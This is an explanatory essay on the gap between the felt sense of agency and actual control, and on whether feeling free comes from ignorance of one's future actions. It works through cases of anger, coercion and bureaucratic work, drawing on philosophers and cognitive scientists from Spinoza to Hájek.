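# The feeling of agency and actual control: why people who act in anger, under coercion or as a cog in a machine do not feel free

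## What is the difference between controlling an action and feeling that it is yours?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. A person who flips a switch and sees the room brighten normally has this experience without noticing it. Actual control is a fact about how a person's conduct depends on their intentions, regardless of what the person feels. Philosophers and psychologists are interested in the gap between the two because people often act on purpose and still feel that the action is hardly theirs. The standard cases are acting in anger, under threat, or as part of a large organisation.

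A woman arguing with her brother about their mother's house means to stay calm. Then she hears herself shout that he has never cared about anybody, and she realizes what she is saying only at roughly the moment he hears it.

A man at a cash machine feels something hard against his back, and someone tells him to take out everything he has. He types his code, collects the notes and hands them over his shoulder.

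A clerk in a benefits office works through a queue of files. Each file comes with an instruction to approve, refuse or ask for documents. She follows it and the next file opens. At nine o'clock she cannot say what she will be doing at ten. A soldier who carries out whatever order comes next is in much the same position.

### Control, agency and ownership

A person has actual control over an action when a change in what they intend would change what they do. The man at the cash machine has it, since he could type the wrong code if he decided to risk it. The clerk has it too, because nothing stops her from clicking "refuse" on a file that says "approve". The woman's case is harder. She would probably lower her voice if her mother walked into the room, and to that extent the shouting still depends on what she wants, even though it feels like something that is happening to her. How much control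 a furious person keeps is an empirical question, and her feeling that she has lost it doesn't settle the matter.

In *Sense of Agency*, the neuroscientist Haggard (2026) distinguishes the facts of agency (who did what) from the experience of agency and from people's judgements about the facts, because the experience can be mistaken in two ways. People may feel that they did something they did not do (a false positive), or do something and not feel responsible for the outcome (a false negative). The experience also comes in degrees. Haggard points out that people feel more or less in control of a horse, or of their own lives.

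In *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, the philosopher Gallagher (2000) separated the sense of agency from the sense of ownership, in definitions that researchers still cite. The sense of agency is the sense of being the one who causes or generates an action. The sense of ownership is the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience, for instance that the moving body is one's own, whether or not one moved it. In ordinary actions, such as reaching for a cup, people have both and cannot tell them apart. Someone who is pushed from behind, or whose arm a doctor lifts during an examination, keeps the sense of ownership but has no sense of agency.

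A person can lose the feeling of agency without being pushed. Gallagher quotes a patient with schizophrenia who reported that a man named Chris put thoughts into her mind: "They're his thoughts." The thoughts occur in her own stream of consciousness, but she does not experience herself as their source. The woman in the quarrel has a similar but much milder loss. The voice is plainly hers, and she doesn't suspect that somebody else is shouting through her, but she feels less like the source of the words.

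Gallagher may separate ownership and agency too sharply. In *Reconstructing the minimal self* (2010), de Haan and de Bruin re-examine the examples that support his distinction and argue that ownership and agency affect each other and blend in various ways. In *Self-defense* (2017), Gallagher defends the sense of ownership against other critics, who want to reduce it to something slighter or drop it altogether. De Haan and de Bruin's graded view seems to fit anger better. Few people who shout in a quarrel feel they have no control over their bodies, but their words seem somewhat less their own than usual.

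### Feeling, judging and feeling free

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) further divides the sense of agency into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency registers automatically, without using concepts, whether one is the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who initiated the movement. It usually builds on the feeling, but also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms. A person alone in a room can conclude that they must have made a noise because nobody else is there, even if they did not feel that they made it.

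This distinction helps explain why the clerk may say both that she refused the application and that it had nothing to do with her. Her judgement that she refused it is correct, and the log-in record would support it, but her feeling of having done so is faint. Courts deal mostly with judgements of this sort, and Haggard observes that a verdict can contradict what the defendant reports having experienced.

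The phrase "sense of agency" covers more than these distinctions suggest. In *Measures of agency*, Grünbaum and Christensen (2020) count four things that researchers study under the name. Some researchers mean the ability to tell whether you or somebody else is the agent, and others mean the feeling of being in control. Either can concern the movements of the body or events outside it. According to Grünbaum and Christensen, experimenters seldom specify which of the four they are studying, so it is often unclear what a result is about. The distinction matters in the clerk's case. She never confuses a colleague's keystroke with her own, so a test of the ability would find nothing wrong with her.

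To feel free, a person must also feel that it is up to them which of several things they do. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a paper about magicians who steer a spectator towards a particular card, separates three reports that people tend to treat as one: "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided". The man at the cash machine can truthfully say that he decided, because he weighed his savings against his safety and quickly made up his mind, but he cannot say that nobody guided him.

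Toida equates perceived freedom with the experience that one could have chosen another option. The robbery is a hard case for this view, because the man knew he could have refused or run. But he had no alternative that a sane person would take, and this, more than a lack of options, seems to make "I could have done something else" sound hollow when he says it.

### Deciding, acting and bringing something about

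In a typical laboratory study of agency a participant presses a button and hears a tone. The experimenter then asks how far the participant felt responsible for the tone, or measures temporal binding, the shortening of the felt interval between an action and its effect. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, objects that such methods pass over the decision to act, and proposes three levels:

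- Decision-level agency is the experience of originating a decision or intention and committing to it ("I chose this option"). It can occur with no movement at all, as when someone deliberately holds back.
- Action-level agency is the experience of initiating and controlling a movement of the body ("I controlled how my hand moved").
- Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an effect in the world ("I made that tone").

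The levels form a chain in which a decision causes a movement and the movement produces an outcome. According to Kong, most research concerns outcomes, a fair amount concerns movements, and almost none concerns decisions. Kong raises this now because generative AI can influence what people decide before they act, but the research gap exists regardless of AI.

Toida gives an example in which only the decision level of agency is missing. An experimenter tells a participant to choose object A, and the participant reaches out, grasps it and gets the intended result. The movement and the result feel like the participant's own, but the experimenter made the choice. In one variation, the participant chooses A freely but software corrects the path of a virtual hand towards it. The sense of agency over the movement then weakens, while the sense of having decided remains. In another, the result occurs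 regardless of what the participant chose and did, and only the sense of agency over the outcome weakens.

The clerk is in the same position as the participant with object A, eight hours a day. Her case also illustrates Kong's strongest claim, that a disturbance at the decision level can compromise a person's autonomy even when she still controls her movements and their outcomes. The quarrel fits less well, because nobody decided for the woman. If she feels that she did not decide either, it is because the decision seems to have been skipped.

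Most of the evidence needed to test Kong's proposed scheme does not exist yet. Kong suggests, for example, comparing people who choose between two options themselves with people who press whichever button a cue specifies, while keeping the movements alike. If the scheme is right, mild stimulation of frontal brain areas involved in forming intentions should reduce the sense of having decided but leave the sense of having moved largely unchanged. In an experiment that Kong cites, participants reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought of theirs had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. The sense of agency therefore does not depend on movement, but this does not show that deciding has a feeling of its own, which the theory requires.

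### When control and feeling come apart

A person can control one link of the chain and not another, so questions about control and feeling make sense only when they are about a particular event. Each cell of the table contains one such event.

| | The person feels in control of it | The person does not feel in control of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Control present** | A woman reaches for a cup and lifts it. | Players at a Ouija board push the pointer and feel that it moves by itself. |
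| **Control absent** | A passenger presses a dead "close" button just as the lift doors shut on a timer. | A man stumbles forward because somebody shoved him. |

The lift passenger makes Haggard's false positive error and the Ouija players make the false negative one. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected examples of both. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, he describes an American couple in Paris who had guests in an apartment overlooking the Eiffel Tower. The couple knew that the tower's lights came on at exactly six, so they opened the drapes shortly before, counted down in secret, and the husband flipped a wall switch at the right second. Wegner offers this as an illusion of control, in which someone feels they did something they did not do. But the husband knew the timetable and can hardly have felt that he lit the tower, so an unsuspecting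 guest at the switch would be a better example.

In an experiment by Wegner and others, described by Synofzik and colleagues, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When they heard an instruction announcing each movement in advance, they reported feeling a high degree of agency over movements they had not made.

Wegner uses the word automatism for the opposite mismatch, in which people do something without feeling that they are doing it. *Mind's Best Trick* lists automatic writing, table turning, dowsing and the Ouija board as examples. In *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace* (2026), people who put themselves into a trance describe something similar. Nearly all of them mentioned movements that came spontaneously or that they could not resist, and one said, "I don't decide the movements." But another said,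 "I know that if the door opens, I will stop." That is very nearly the definition of actual control, even though this person felt they had none during the trance. It is only a prediction, since nobody opened the door, but one would predict the same of the woman in the quarrel if her mother came in.

The robbed man and the clerk do not fit neatly into either of the upper cells, because they feel in control of their fingers but not of the loss of the money or the refusal of the claim.

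### Three reasons for not knowing what one will do

At some point, all three people also did not know what they would do next. People can lack this knowledge for quite different reasons.

Someone reading a menu does not know what they will order because they have not decided, not because they lack information about themselves. They will find out by choosing, and before then there may be no fact about what they will order.

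A person can also fail to foresee their own state. On the way to her brother's house, the woman had already decided to stay calm. She did not know that she would shout, because she did not foresee how angry she would become or how little her decision would restrain her by then. Other people can sometimes predict this better, and her brother may have expected it.

In other cases somebody else decides. The clerk does not know what she will do at ten o'clock because that is up to a supervisor, or to rules written by people she has never met. The decision may already be on someone else's screen. She knows she will do whatever the next instruction says, but she has to wait to find out what that is.

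The man at the cash machine is like the clerk. Once he has heard the robber's demand, he knows exactly what he is about to do, but he does not know what will happen after that. The robber will decide whether he walks to a second machine or lies face down on the pavement.

So none of them is in the position of the person with the menu. This is a problem for the ignorance account, an old idea that we feel free because we don't know what we will do or what causes us to do it. The woman, the man and the clerk all had some of that ignorance, yet they did not feel free.

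## Is feeling free the same as not knowing what you will do next?

The ignorance account has two main versions. Spinoza thought that people feel free because they do not know what causes their wishes, while later writers thought it was because they cannot know what they are about to do. A person can have either kind of ignorance without the other. A smoker may know that she will light a cigarette after lunch but not why she craves one. Someone who knows why he is hungry may still not know whether he will order soup or a sandwich.

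### Not knowing the causes

In the appendix to part 1 of the *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Spinoza starts from the claim that everybody is born ignorant of the causes of things, wants their own advantage, and is conscious of wanting it. He infers that people think they are free because they notice their wishes but never think about what led them to have those wishes.

In *Letter 62 (58) to G. H. Schaller*, from October 1674, Spinoza imagines a stone set moving by an external cause. While it moves, the stone becomes able to think, and knows that it is trying as hard as it can to keep going. Since it is aware only of this effort, it would believe that it keeps moving only because it wants to. Spinoza thought that people who boast of their freedom make the same mistake. The stone could make this mistake without being in doubt about what it will do next.

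Spinoza rejected the belief that human choices are uncaused. *The Causes of Our Belief in Free Will* (Melamed 2017) quotes his definition of a free thing as one that exists from the necessity of its nature alone and is the only thing that determines its actions. No human being meets that standard. But in the letter Spinoza also accepts an ordinary sense of "free", in which people are free when they are not acting against their will. The man at the cash machine is unfree in this sense too.

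People often know why they are doing something without feeling any less free. Someone who runs indoors because it has started to rain knows the cause of the running as well as the man being robbed knows the cause of his typing his code. So the fact that the man knows the cause and does not feel free is not good evidence for Spinoza's view.

Anger is a harder test because Spinoza used it as an example. In the letter, an angry child thinks it freely wishes for revenge, and a drunk thinks he speaks freely when he says things he will later want to take back. In another passage of the *Ethics*, Spinoza adds that such talkers are "in reality unable to restrain their impulse to talk." If he is right, the woman who shouted at her brother should have felt free while she was shouting.

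The disagreement may be partly about timing, since the drunk changes his mind only when he is sober, and people often say "I lost control" after the event. But the two kinds of anger also differ, because Spinoza's child knows it wants revenge before it takes any, whereas the woman had no wish to shout until she heard herself doing it. Someone who spends an evening composing a vicious letter is more like the child, and may well feel free the whole time.

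### Not knowing the act

In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein identified free will with the fact that "future actions cannot be known now." His reason was a general one about causes. A conclusion follows from its premises by logical necessity, but no event follows from an earlier event in that way, so nobody can deduce the future from the present. Mion (2017), in *Tractatus 5.1362*, sets out the argument in three premises:

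1. A person has free will if and only if they cannot know their own future actions.
2. If they could know them, causes would necessitate their effects.
3. Causes do not necessitate their effects.

The last two premises imply that people cannot know their future actions, and it then follows from the first that they have free will. Mion defends this reading against Pasquale Frascolla, who thinks that Wittgenstein took free will for granted and inferred from it that causes do not necessitate anything. Frascolla also thinks that, for Wittgenstein, a statement about a future action is not yet true or false. But on Mion's reading, it may already be true that a sea battle will take place tomorrow, and people are free because they cannot know it.

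Wittgenstein was writing about freedom, not the feeling of it. His remark would not work as a theory of the feeling, because the ignorance he describes covers everything in the future. Mion cites another remark from the *Tractatus*, that nobody knows whether the sun will rise tomorrow. By that standard, a man with hay fever does not know that he will sneeze this week, just as he does not know what he will order from a menu. This ignorance therefore cannot explain why he feels free when he orders but not when he sneezes.

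The brain scientist Donald MacKay looked for a kind of unpredictability that applies to choices but not to sneezes. He published the argument in a 1960 paper on the "logical indeterminacy" of a free choice, and an early version appears in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*. We may suppose that you are about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast, that your brain is deterministic, and that an observer knows its complete state and can calculate without limit.

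1. The observer calculates that you will choose porridge. If he keeps quiet, he will be right.
2. Instead, he shows you the prediction.
3. Reading it changes your brain, so he based his calculation on a state that your brain is no longer in.
4. He can try to allow for the effect of reading, but then he must allow for the effect of the revised prediction, and so on.

MacKay calls an action involuntary if somebody could show you a prediction of it and you would still be unable to help or hinder it. A sneeze is involuntary once it has gone far enough. An action is voluntary if no prediction of it would stay valid once you had seen it. MacKay suggests that the freedom we feel when we choose is our "conscious and demonstrable power to defy" anyone who tries to tell us what we will choose.

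Fink objects in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that the regress in the last step need not be endless, because the observer might find a prediction that already takes account of its own effect. With two dishes, let *r*(*p*) be what you eat after hearing the prediction *p*. The prediction comes true if *r*(*p*) = *p*. If you will have porridge whatever you hear, the prediction "porridge" comes true. If you go along with whatever you hear, either prediction comes true. Every prediction fails only if you always do the opposite.

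MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) gives a partial answer. Anyone who accepts an astronomer's theory and data is logically committed to the astronomer's date for the next eclipse, but MacKay held that a prediction of a choice can have one truth-value for onlookers and another for the person choosing. Even an eater who went along with the announcement could have made it false. Fink disagrees, arguing that if an onlooker's prediction is objectively true, the person choosing is simply ignorant of a fact. He still thinks this ignorance is essential to a free choice while the person is deliberating, but that being unpredictable to other people has nothing to do with freedom.

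MacKay's test gives the wrong answer for the man at the cash machine. If a bystander told him that he was about to hand over his money, he could prove the prediction false by typing the wrong code. He therefore hands over the money voluntarily in MacKay's sense, yet he does not feel free. The clerk could defy a prediction just as easily. Being able to defy a prediction is a good sign of actual control, but people who can do it may still feel that they have no choice.

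### Lloyd's proof

In *A Turing test for free will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that nobody has a general way to predict their own decisions faster than by making them. He calls anything that makes decisions a decider, and assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no decisions.

We can number the deciders and the questions, and write *d*(*k*) for the answer that decider *d* gives to question *k*. Some deciders never reach an answer. No program can determine, for every *d* and *k*, whether *d* will answer and, if so, what *d*(*k*) is. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish running on that input, and Lloyd's result is a simple extension of Turing's.

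Real decisions have deadlines, however. Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee in time. So he gives each decider a limit of *T* steps and counts a failure to answer by then as a "no". Prediction is now possible, because a program can run the decider until the deadline and see what it answers. Lloyd asks whether any program could predict every decider's answer without ever taking longer than the decider itself.

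Suppose that *f* could. Its predictions would fill a table with a row for every decider and a column for every question. The corner of such a table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider 1** | yes | no | no |
| **Decider 2** | yes | no | yes |
| **Decider 3** | no | no | yes |

We can now build a contrary decider, *g*. When it gets question *k*, it uses *f* to look up decider *k*'s answer to that question and gives the opposite answer. In this table the diagonal entries are yes, no, yes, so *g* answers no, yes, no. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and from decider 3 on question 3.

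If *f* works within the time limit, so does *g*, because *g* only adds the step of swapping "yes" and "no". So *g* is itself one of the deciders, with its own row and number. But when *g* gets the question with that number, it must give both the answer in the table and the opposite answer, because it does the opposite of what *f* predicts, like the person who always eats the other dish. This is a contradiction, so *f* cannot exist. Any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

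Lloyd then applies the same argument to deciders that can simulate other deciders, including themselves, and concludes that such a decider cannot answer every question about her own decisions. He also argues that, under a time limit, she needs longer to simulate her own decision-making than to decide.

He ends with a test that deciders give themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning, meaning reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
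3. Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. Lloyd thinks anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat is a decider but fails the test because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system meets the conditions, though he adds that it need not be conscious.

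### What the proof leaves open

Lloyd proves that no method can quickly predict every decision, but a particular decision can still be easy to predict, and he gives an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, though his wife knew all along what he would order.

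Lloyd uses the story to show that other people can foresee a choice that is hidden from the person making it. But it also shows that the theorem does not explain why the choice was hidden from him. The rule "Lloyd always orders the chile rellenos" predicts his lunch much faster than simulating his brain would, and he had as much evidence for it as his wife did. Perhaps he did not try to predict his order because he was busy choosing it. If he felt free because he did not know what he would order, he could easily have avoided that ignorance.

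Lloyd only suggests that people feel free because they don't know what they will do next. He cites surveys in which most people say both that the world is mechanistic and that they have free will, a combination his argument would make reasonable. But the surveys and his test both concern a general belief in free will, so the man at the cash machine would give the same four answers with a gun at his back as without one.

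Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, discuss Lloyd's proof alongside an earlier idea of Stephen Wolfram's. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its result without simulating it in full detail, and he suspected that the apparent freedom of the will comes from this irreducibility. Krumm and Müller accept that arguments of this kind may explain some of what free will feels like, but think they provide little evidence about whether anyone is actually free.

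Krumm and Müller imagine John Smith, a cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan him and his flat in the evening, and a computer in a locked safe works out what he will cook. The computer may finish before or after breakfast. They argue that the timing cannot affect whether John chose freely. It also cannot affect how John feels over breakfast, as long as nobody opens the safe.

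Krumm and Müller would ask whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If it did, those thoughts are a source of the decision, and the simulation contains another copy of John. They conjecture that most processes are like this, but have not proved it. Their question also helps with the clerk in the benefits office. Anyone can predict what she will do with the next file by reading the instruction, without reproducing her thoughts about the applicant.

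### Yudkowsky's fuller version

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Ultimate Source*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that instead of deciding whether the sensation of freedom is true or false, we should ask when it is present and when it is absent. His example is a person outside a burning orphanage who agonises about whether to run in. He describes the sensation as having four conditions:

- The person believes that there are several actions they could carry out.
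- They believe that nothing would interfere with any of them.
- They do not yet know which one they will take.
- They are in the process of judging the consequences by their own emotions and morals.

The first condition concerns how people plan. They treat an option as reachable if they could take it by deciding to, even if they will certainly decide against it. Yudkowsky thinks this sense of reachability is compatible with determinism, and that people are mistaken when they take it to mean that nothing determined their choice. He says the feeling can be absent in a jail cell, or when a decision is so forced that the person never felt uncertain about it.

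He uses the last condition to answer the objection that the true source of a rescue is the superhero comics the rescuer read as a child. The comic-book writers never imagined this fire or agonised about it. They may have helped to make the person standing in front of the building, but that person has to make the choice.

### Byrnes on the felt self

In *The Active Self*, Byrnes (2024) tries to explain why people feel that they have a self that makes free decisions. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. A rock in the hand soon stops being surprising. The specks of static on a television stay unpredictable, but people stop attending to them because nobody cares about individual specks. A live mouse keeps doing things that are both unpredictable and worth watching. People come to treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse itself,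 as they treat whiteness as a property of a shirt. Byrnes calls the property "vitalistic force". A complicated clockwork machine may surprise people just as often, but they attribute this to their own ignorance of the gears.

People see something as wanting a result if they cannot predict its movements but can predict where the movements will lead. An onlooker cannot foresee exactly how a woman will reach for her coffee, for example, but can foresee that she will drink it. Byrnes thinks that people find the same pattern in their own minds. An appealing idea comes up and plans for achieving it follow, but nobody can predict what the plans will be. So people come to believe that something inside them produces these surprises, wants things and makes decisions. Byrnes calls it the Active Self and thinks that nothing in the brain corresponds to it. Because the Active Self seems unpredictable by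 nature, people cannot imagine that it has causes.

This partly explains Spinoza's observation. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised July 2026), Byrnes tells readers that they want food because an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which acts on neurons that control motivation. He expects most readers to feel a little less free on hearing this, as if the hormone were controlling them. Spinoza would have said that they feel less free because they are less ignorant of what causes their desire.

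Byrnes also says that people do not attribute everything their brains do to the Active Self. They exclude blurting something out, losing their temper and unwelcome urges. His example is a person who wants to get up but cannot leave a soft pillow. The thought of getting up is a thought about oneself ("me, out of bed"), and people take the appeal of such thoughts as a sign of what the self wants. The pillow's softness is also appealing, but it involves no thought about oneself, so the person experiences the wish to stay in bed as a force working against them.

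Byrnes bases this on introspection and general ideas about how brains learn, and reports no experiment that tests it. Surprise also cannot be what distinguishes the self from an urge in his account, because the woman's shouting surprised her more than anything she had deliberately said that evening, yet she felt less like its source. The self and the urge differ in the kind of thought that led to the action. Why people stand behind some wishes and disown others is a further question, which philosophers discuss as identification.

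### Five cases

The quarrel, the robbery and the clerk's job are already evidence against the bare ignorance account. The table applies the fuller accounts to these cases and to two more, a tic and a coin toss. In all five, people usually feel less free than normal or not free at all. The last column applies Byrnes's ideas to some cases he does not discuss.

| Case | Does the person know what they will do? | Which of Yudkowsky's conditions fails? | Where does the action come from, in Byrnes's terms? |
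|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting in anger | No | Nobody is judging consequences | Outside the felt self |
| Handing over money at gunpoint | Yes, once he has heard the demand | The outcome is not in doubt | The felt self, which wants to survive |
| Following instructions all day | No | Somebody else has judged the consequences | Mostly from the supervisor |
| A tic | Often not | The person cannot count on being able to stay still | Outside the felt self |
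| Letting a coin decide | No | The coin replaces the judging | From the coin, which is random and wants nothing |

Not knowing what you will do next does not distinguish these cases from an ordinary choice at lunch. Four of the five people do not know what they will do, and they differ from the diner in other ways. The woman is not weighing anything up, and the person with the tic cannot count on being able to stay still. Knowing the causes of your actions does not distinguish the cases either, since people with tics seldom know what is happening in their nervous systems.

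The coin toss is the best test of ignorance alone, because people who decide by tossing a coin have no idea what they will do until it lands. Lloyd remarks that the coin then makes the decision, not the person. MacKay thought that chance events in the brain would, if anything, leave people feeling less in control. People who toss a coin can still feel free to ignore the result, and some find out what they want by noticing that the result disappoints them. But then they feel free because of their own preference, which they now know.

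A defender of the ignorance account could reply that the only ignorance that counts is not knowing how one's own deliberation will end. This is close to Fink's view, and it deals with the coin, the tic and the clerk. But it adds deliberation as a second condition, and that condition, rather than ignorance, separates the cases.

The robbery is the only case in the table where Yudkowsky's account depends on what the person knows, so suppose that detail is different. The man hesitates for half a minute, considers shouting, running and typing the wrong code, and does not know which he will do. He judges the consequences by his own fear and his own idea of what his savings are worth. Three of Yudkowsky's conditions now hold, yet it is hard to believe that he feels free.

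Whether Yudkowsky's account gives the right answer depends on whether the gun counts as interference. The gun doesn't stop the man from refusing, but it makes refusing terrible. If "interference" covers only things that prevent an action, the account gives the wrong answer. If it also covers people who deliberately make the alternatives worse, the account gives the right answer, but it must then specify which ways of making them worse count. A shop that raises its prices also makes one of a customer's options worse, but few customers feel coerced. Byrnes's account correctly implies that the man himself decides to hand over the money, but it doesn't explain why his own decision should feel forced.

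### A forum disagrees about predicting oneself

In June 2013 a LessWrong user asked the forum, *How would not having free will feel to you?* The question followed a run of debates about free will, which the user attributed to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had just published *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay about whether human behaviour might be physically unpredictable even in principle. Such unpredictability is different from being unable to foresee one's own choices, and commenters discussed both.

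One participant said they would feel they had no free will if they could predict their own actions with certainty, as if from a complete table of their responses. This is what we would expect on the ignorance account. But another said they would feel as if they had no will at all if they could not predict their own actions. A third would feel unfree if they discovered that their responses to the same situation sometimes varied at random. A fourth said that if nothing could predict them even in principle, their wants would have nothing to do with them.

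These answers come from a few self-selected people, most of whom were imagining something that had never happened to them, and people can be wrong about how they would feel. But the ignorance account is supposed to describe a feeling that everybody knows, and these people connected that feeling with opposite things, which counts somewhat against the account. The user who began the thread concluded from the replies that people who argue about free will are often not talking about the same thing.

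Reports of actual experience are more useful, and they mostly concern control. One participant said that "the absence of free will" described much of the past eight years. This person would tell themselves to do something, wait, and find that they were not doing it. They could not foresee what they would end up doing, which is supposed to make people feel free, yet they felt they lacked free will. Another participant compared the loss of free will to a video game in which the player is used to looking around, and the game suddenly turns the character's head.

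Some participants doubted that predicting oneself would feel bad. One predicted that in a few minutes they would turn off the computer and buy groceries on the way home, and said people reliably make such predictions all the time. Another replied with the philosopher David Velleman's idea of epistemic freedom, that a person can correctly expect to do one thing while being just as entitled to expect another.

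## Can a person know what they will do and still feel free?

A tennis player who says "I'm going to lose this match" may be predicting it, or she may have decided to lose on purpose. She expects to lose in both cases, but the philosopher Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates them by the question she has answered. If she predicts that she will lose, she has asked whether she will, and her answer is based on evidence such as her opponent's serve. A spectator could answer the same question from the same evidence. If she decides to lose, she has asked whether to lose, and her answer is based on reasons to lose, such as saving her strength for next week.

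According to the ignorance account, people feel free because they don't know what they will do. A player who has decided how a match will end is a problem for this account, because she knows the outcome and it is still up to her. In the late 1950s, several philosophers in Britain treated this kind of knowledge as central to acting on purpose.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, uses "prediction" broadly enough to cover estimates of the future, orders and expressions of intention. She distinguishes intentions by how the speaker would justify them, and thinks it is useless to look inside oneself for a feeling that marks them off. Someone who says "I'm going to be sick" can point to evidence, such as a churning stomach, while someone who says "I'm going for a walk" gives a reason for walking. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*,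 her test is whether the question "Why?", asked as a request for such a reason, applies to what people say they will do. If it does, they are expressing an intention and not merely predicting.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. Anscombe calls the shopper's kind of knowledge practical knowledge. People have this knowledge of what they are doing because they intend it, not because they watch themselves.

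The woman who shouted at her brother was in the detective's position. She found out what she was saying by hearing it, and that is what makes her case odd. Nobody is puzzled that she couldn't foresee the remark an hour earlier.

A loss of practical knowledge may explain why angry people feel that their words got away from them, but the clerk in the benefits office and the man at the cash machine have lost none. Anscombe remarks that a shopping list works in the same way whether the shopper wrote it or his wife gave it to him. Similarly, the clerk follows other people's instructions all day, but when she clicks "refuse" she knows, without observing herself, that she is refusing a claim. The man also knows exactly what he is doing, and why.

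### Certain because one has decided

In their 1958 article *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire and the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart examined how people become certain of what they will do. *Intentionality in Herbert Hart's legal philosophy* (Ogleznev, 2011) sets out the sentences they compared. A person can go from "I am not sure which of these I like best" to "I know which I like", and from "I think I will do it, but I am not sure" to "I know now what I will do", and nobody expects them to have gathered evidence in between. Hampshire and Hart argued that this kind of certainty about one's own voluntary act is necessarily connected with having decided on it.

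In the encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction*, Oldenquist (1967) doubts that deciding gives anyone knowledge of the future. A person who has decided to do something tomorrow may falter, change their mind or die overnight. On his view, people learn only what they have decided. The quarrel supports this view, because the woman was certain that she would stay calm but did not. Anscombe could reply that the woman's mistake, like the shopper's, was in what she did and not in her plan, but her expectation was still false, so it was not knowledge.

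If people become certain by deciding, it seems that they can't be certain beforehand. The philosopher Carl Ginet argued for this in 1962. Suppose that I already know what I will try to do tomorrow. Then either I have made up my mind, or I think that the matter isn't up to me. In neither case is there anything left for me to decide. Ginet went on to argue that decisions have no causes:

1. If a decision could have a cause, it would be possible for the person to know it before making it.
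2. That is not possible.
3. So decisions cannot have causes.

The first step is the weak one, because an event can have causes without everyone being able to predict it in every situation. Other people might see a cause of my decision that I don't. Philosophers still argue about Ginet's starting point, that nobody can know what they will do while they are still deciding, but that claim does not depend on the first step.

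### Does deliberating require ignorance?

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two versions of the claim that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it. The weaker version is that people choosing between options must regard each one as something they might seriously do. The stronger version is that they should not even assign probabilities to what they will choose.

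Levi argues for the stronger version with a bet. Suppose you can have coffee or tea, and you prefer coffee. Somebody offers you a ticket that pays £10 if you choose coffee. You should be willing to pay any price up to £10 for it, because you can choose coffee and collect. Levi treats a person's probability for an event as the fair price of such a ticket divided by the prize, which here is 10/10, or 1. So you must be certain that you will choose coffee. But then tea is no longer something you might choose, and with only one option, the rules of rational choice have nothing to work on. To avoid this, Levi says you should have no probability for your own choice while you are making it. He allows that people could attach probabilities to their own options if they never used them to work out what the options are worth, but he thinks such numbers would be useless.

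But the bet changes the situation, because a ticket that pays out if the person has coffee gives them a new reason to have it. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, concludes that the argument shows only that betting is a bad way to measure these probabilities.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that people can rationally and usefully assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) he imagines someone at dinner choosing between red and white wine. While undecided, this person can still judge that they are more likely to drink red wine than to drink red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers may think themselves more likely to accept one of them when the dean suddenly adds $10,000 to the salary. Hájek also points out that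 a ban on assigning such probabilities would rule out predictions about other people. If I am choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and I know that my wife will worry if and only if I go to Iraq, then under the ban I could have no opinion about how likely she is to worry.

Levi's argument also assumes that rational people are sure they will choose rationally. Hájek replies that they needn't be sure of this, and that even if they were, they would still have to work out which option was the rational one.

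Hájek seems right about probabilities between 0 and 1. But this only slightly weakens the ignorance account, because a person who is 70% sure they will have the red wine still doesn't know what they will choose. It is harder to say whether someone can be certain of what they will do and still have the decision to make.

Hieronymi thinks so. In one of her examples, you are considering whether to adopt a child. Your best friend is confident that you will. You trust her, so you are confident too, and you may even start planning around it. But you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. You slowly come to see them that way, and then you decide. You never had to forget what she told you, and your faith in her judgement only grew. Hieronymi has the confidence come from a friend because, if you had become sure by going over the reasons for adopting, an opponent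 could say that you had already decided.

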